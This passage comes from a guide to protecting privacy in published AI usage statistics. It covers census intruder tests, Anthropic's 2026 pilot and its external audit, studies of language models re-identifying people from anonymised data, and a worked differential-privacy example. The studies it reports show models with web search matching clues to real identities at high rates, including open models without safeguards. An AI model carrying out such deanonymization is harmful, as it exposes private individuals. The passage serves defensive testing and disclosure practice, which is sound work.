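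ONS collected such evidence before publishing the 2011 census tables. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes how 18 people, nearly all ONS staff, were recruited to attack 89 draft tables for areas they had chosen. Each tester had one laptop with the tables and another with internet access, a guide to finding people online, up to £50 for paid websites, and about three and a half hours. Testers wrote down the name and address of anyone they thought they had found, and how confident they were. The researchers then checked each claim against the scanned census form.

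The testers made more than 50 claims:

| Tester's confidence | Claims that were correct |
|---|---:|
| 80–100% | 47% |
| 60–79% | 67% |
| 40–59% | 38% |
| 20–39% | 11% |
| 0–19% | 0% |

ONS wanted most claims to be wrong, and slightly more than half were. Even testers who felt almost certain were wrong more often than right, partly because ONS had swapped some households between areas and people misread tables or misremembered their own census answers. Testers learned something new about the person in only a tiny number of cases.

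That standard would be too lenient for a chatbot company. If nearly half of all claims about who had asked about bankruptcy were correct, the release would not have protected the people those claims correctly identified.

All but one of the claims concerned someone the tester knew personally. Testers were correct in 61% of claims about themselves or their families and 36% of claims about neighbours. The only claim made by linking internet research to a table was wrong. A chatbot company that tests a release only with people who don't know its users may therefore miss the people most likely to recognise one.

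Tudor and colleagues acknowledge that ONS staff from a few areas are not typical intruders. The testers also had fewer similar tables than the full release would contain, so they had fewer chances to subtract one from another. The test still helped ONS decide which tables to prioritize for review, because a handful, nearly all of which included both age and sex, produced more than half of the claims.

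ONS ran another test on the planned outputs of the 2021 census. As ONS (2024) reports in *Comparison of post-tabular statistical disclosure control methods*, testers were on average 74% confident in their claims, although they knew the figures contained noise. Such confidence can damage public trust even when the claims are wrong, so for sensitive subjects ONS sometimes prefers a cruder rule that hides counts below 10 and rounds the rest to the nearest 5. In ONS's comparison, this rule changed the figures about ten times as much in total as cell keys did, but it left no small counts for people to guess about.

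### Anthropic's pilot

Anthropic's 2026 pilot is the most fully documented test of an AI usage release. Anthropic's partners were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each partner studied about 250,000 conversations, from Claude's chat service for the two university labs and from Claude Code for METR.

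Each group wrote its questions and tried them on WildChat, where it could compare the results with the conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final design, and the company ran it on Claude conversations. Anthropic staff read every cluster before the researchers saw any of the output.

The trial on WildChat was a weak test. Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories with Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. The trial could miss privacy problems for the same reason, since a question that produces harmless clusters from stories and games might produce sensitive ones from legal and financial advice.

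The Anthropic appendix gives these results for the manual review:

| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These percentages combine redactions made for privacy, for poor cluster quality, and for describing how users had got around Claude's safeguards, so they are not rates of privacy failure. The Oxford figures also leave out a facet that Anthropic withdrew because it suspected the prompt was badly worded. If Anthropic reported its privacy redactions separately, readers could see how often the automated steps had missed a privacy problem.

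Anthropic then gave the clusters and its threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. It identified no users and found no violation of the threat model.

The team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained distinctive details of the tool. Anthropic did not redact the cluster because nobody could connect the project to a particular person or organisation. It considers a leak about a private tool very unlikely, since many unrelated users would have to be using the tool.

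In response to that finding, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums, make its wording less distinctive and use the team's linking method. It also plans to keep working with outside testers.

Anthropic updated the threat model after the test, and the published version cites the Imperial finding as an example of what does not count as a harm. Anthropic's reasoning is sound, but outsiders cannot check exactly what the testers were asked to look for. A publisher can avoid this problem by publishing the threat model it gave the testers alongside any later version.

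### What a failed attack proves

In the Imperial audit, one capable team with two weeks and the tools of mid-2026 did not identify anyone in one set of clusters. Someone who knows a user well, such as a sister, might still identify them, and the next study might be less safe. The team worked only from finished clusters, so, as Annamalai and colleagues point out, the audit did not test an attack in which someone plants conversations.

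A release can still expose people even if testers identify nobody. Suppose testers choose 100 of a release's 2,500 clusters at random, investigate each one thoroughly and identify nobody. At 95% confidence, people could still be identifiable in as many as 3% of the clusters, or 75. A publisher should therefore report how many clusters the testers examined closely and how long they had.

A chatbot company may not be able to check a tester's claim against the original records, as ONS could with census forms. Anthropic, for example, promises that nobody reads the conversations behind a study, so checking a tester's claim that a cluster describes a certain baker could mean breaking that promise.

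The company could ask 20 employees to volunteer real conversations for a private test copy of the release, then ask strangers, colleagues and relatives to try to identify the volunteers. The volunteers could confirm or reject each claim. If relatives found volunteers whom the strangers missed, the company would learn how much it had underestimated the effect of private knowledge. A larger group would be better, because even if the searchers found none of the 20, that result would be consistent with a success rate of up to 14%.

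### How well language models identify people

Several teams have measured how well language models can identify people from clues left in anonymised data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on Netflix's film ratings. They gave a model two of a person's ratings, with the dates shifted by up to three weeks and some of the scores changed by one star, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 anonymous users. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the specialised method designed for the original attack. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, so the result depends heavily on the model.

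Ko and colleagues also gave 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006 to a model with web access. They excluded histories in which people searched for their own names, and chose ones that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. The model named 10 people whose identities the researchers could support with public evidence. Those users became easier to find almost twenty years after AOL published their searches.

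A model can also identify people from ordinary text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, and asked a model to find the person online. The model correctly identified 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

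Researchers have also tried to re-identify people in Anthropic's own data. In 2025, the company published 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, matched 6 of 24 scientists to their published work. Lermen and colleagues believe they identified 9 of 33. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that survived repeated checks. Nobody outside Anthropic has the real names, so these figures are uncertain.

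Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names, so they knew whom each interview was based on. They tested 15 set-ups, which differed in the model, its reasoning effort and its access to web search. The best five each identified 47% to 48% of the people.

These rates don't apply directly to a cluster release, because the people in the Hacker News and Reddit experiments had made themselves easy to find and the models had far more text about each person than a two-sentence cluster description contains. But the models did use clues like the bakery's debt to its flour supplier.

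The experiments should change how publishers test:

- **Removing names is not enough.** On 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved, Wen and Li masked names and similar identifiers with standard software. At least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of them.
- **Old tests expire.** On the same 143 interviews before masking, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning effort. GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new, so progress over time explains only part of the gap, but a publisher that relied on it would have missed more than half of the people at risk.
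- **A refusal is not a failure.** When Wen and Li told the models to protect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, yet its searches had turned up the right person's name in 62% of cases. Testers should count refusals separately and include models that anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards. Two such models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the best five.
- **Models can tell when they are right.** For the six strongest set-ups with web search, between 89% and 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct. An attacker could run thousands of cheap searches and keep only the confident answers.

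A publisher can repeat its attack tests on old releases as models improve, and use the results to decide how much detail to include in the next release.

### What a release should state

To let readers judge a release, the publisher should state the unit of protection, the sample size and sampling window, the minimum count in accounts, and its rules for hiding and merging categories. If it uses differential privacy, it should also give ε, δ and the total ε for everything published from the same people's data. It should report the results of its tests, including who attacked the release and with which models.

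Finally, it should estimate the error in each figure from sampling, noise and mislabelling. OpenAI warns that its figures for individual US states vary more than its global ones because they come from fewer messages. Publishing the number of messages behind each figure, with noise added to the count, would let readers estimate how much more the state figures vary.

The largest AI publishers disclose different parts of this:

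| Release | Sample | Published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 pilot | About 250,000 conversations per study | Minimum numbers of conversations and accounts, with no values given in the threat model |
| OpenAI, Signals version 1.0 | 100,000 messages a month | ε = 2 and δ = 1/N for each message; rare work activities merged |
| Iscenko and colleagues, Google's ATLAS | 14,653,926 interactions over two weeks | At least 10 users per cluster |
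| Microsoft's Bing Copilot, early adopters study | 686,722 conversations | At least 50 users per country; at most 20 conversations per user |

The settings alone are not enough to rank these releases by safety, because the settings protect different units and apply to different stages of the work. Anthropic's pilot includes a detailed account of an outside attack, which OpenAI's guide lacks, but OpenAI gives the formula for its noise. Google reports testing accuracy by generating synthetic conversations from official job and activity categories and measuring how often its system recovered the right category. A company can pass such a test and still expose someone, because a correct label on a tiny group reveals more than a wrong one.

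### Whether publishing settings helps attackers

Agencies disagree about how much to disclose about their protection methods. The US Census Bureau published the algorithm it used for the 2020 census but kept many details of its earlier data-swapping method secret. ONS planned a compromise for the 2021 census, explained setting by setting in the UK Statistics Authority paper.

ONS intended to keep its swapping rate secret. If readers knew that it had swapped 5% of households, they could treat an apparent disclosure as 95% likely to be true. It also planned to hide which characteristics made a household a priority for swapping, because they would show which households it had probably left alone. Finally, it planned to keep the maximum size of the cell-key noise secret, because a reader who knows the limits can compare several tables and narrow down the true count.

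ONS planned to publish the overall share of cells it changed. Readers could estimate this share anyway from totals that do not add up, and ONS preferred to publish it rather than let someone who worked it out appear to have broken the protection.

Secrecy also harms honest users. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) had to use its own version of swapping, built from bureau publications, court documents and interviews with employees. It found that swapping and the 2020 system could bias a statistic in different directions even when their errors were of similar size. Researchers who do not know how an agency changed its data cannot correct for such a bias.

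Whether a setting is safe to publish depends on the method. Swapping relies partly on readers not knowing which records moved, so publishing its details can weaken the protection. Differential privacy was designed to work even when everyone knows the settings, so a publisher that uses it can state ε, δ and the noise distribution in full. It only has to keep the random numbers secret. A publisher can also state its minimum counts with little loss of protection.

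Two kinds of information do deserve secrecy. ONS planned not to explain why it had refused a table for a particular area, because the reason would partly describe the unsafe data. A chatbot company can likewise report how many clusters it removed for each reason without saying why it removed each one. A company may also delay publishing the details of a successful attack until it has fixed the weakness. According to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, the Census Bureau held back its detailed analysis of the 2010 weaknesses until it could test the 2020 system for similar ones.

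### Finishing the example table

The fictional chatbot company is preparing its table of 2,300 conversations for publication. It decides to protect accounts, so it keeps one randomly chosen conversation from each account active in October. The South shopkeeper now has one conversation in the table instead of 300. Suppose this leaves about 1,400 conversations, one per account, including 2 about bankruptcy from Island.

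Each account is now in only one of the nine inner cells, so the company can add Laplace noise with a scale of 1 to each cell and achieve ε = 1 for accounts. It rounds the results and calculates the totals from them:

| Topic | North | South | Island | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding help | 561 | 380 | 41 | 982 |
| Bankruptcy advice | 30 | 7 | 4 | 41 |
| Health questions | 209 | 154 | 16 | 379 |
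| Total | 800 | 541 | 61 | 1,402 |

This draft already has a formal guarantee, and nobody can recover a true count by subtraction. But the count of 4 for bankruptcy on Island is twice the true figure, so it is useless to researchers. It would also lead the neighbours to guess, and the ONS tests suggest that they would trust their guesses too much.

Before seeing the results, the company set a minimum of 10 accounts for ordinary topics and 50 for debt and illness. Bankruptcy is below its minimum even in the national total, and health is below its minimum in the Island region. The company therefore combines bankruptcy with health, and Island with South. It bases these decisions on the noisy figures and adds those same figures together, so the merging uses none of the privacy budget.

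| Topic | North | South and Island | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding help | 561 | 421 | 982 |
| Health and debt | 239 | 181 | 420 |
| Total | 800 | 602 | 1,402 |

The company then asks 12 people, four from each region, to attack the table using web search and two current language models. They identify nobody, but one tester notices that a planned blog post gives separate figures for South. Readers could subtract these from the combined column and recover the draft figures for Island. The company changes the post to use the combined region.

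It publishes the table with this statement:

| Item | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Unit of protection | One account |
| Data | All accounts active from 1 to 31 October, with one random conversation from each |
| Minimum count | 10 accounts per cell, or 50 for debt and illness, checked after adding noise |
| Merging | Bankruptcy with health, and Island with South; no cells hidden |
| Noise | Laplace, with ε = 1 and δ = 0 for this table |
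| Total budget | ε of at most 5 per account per year: four quarterly tables and one annual table |
| Error from noise | Usually within 6 accounts for a cell and 9 for the overall total |
| Error from labelling | About 5% of conversations mislabelled in a test on public data |
| Attack test | 12 testers for one day each, with web search and two language models; nobody identified, and one overlap with another publication corrected |

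Mislabelling could put about 70 accounts in the wrong row, a much larger error than the noise would cause. The company should therefore improve its classifier before it considers weakening the privacy protection to make the figures more accurate.

The finished table no longer shows how many people asked about bankruptcy, and Island has no figures of its own. The company has reserved part of the year's budget for an annual table of rare topics. Bankruptcy could have its own national row in that table if it comes up in at least 50 accounts during the year.
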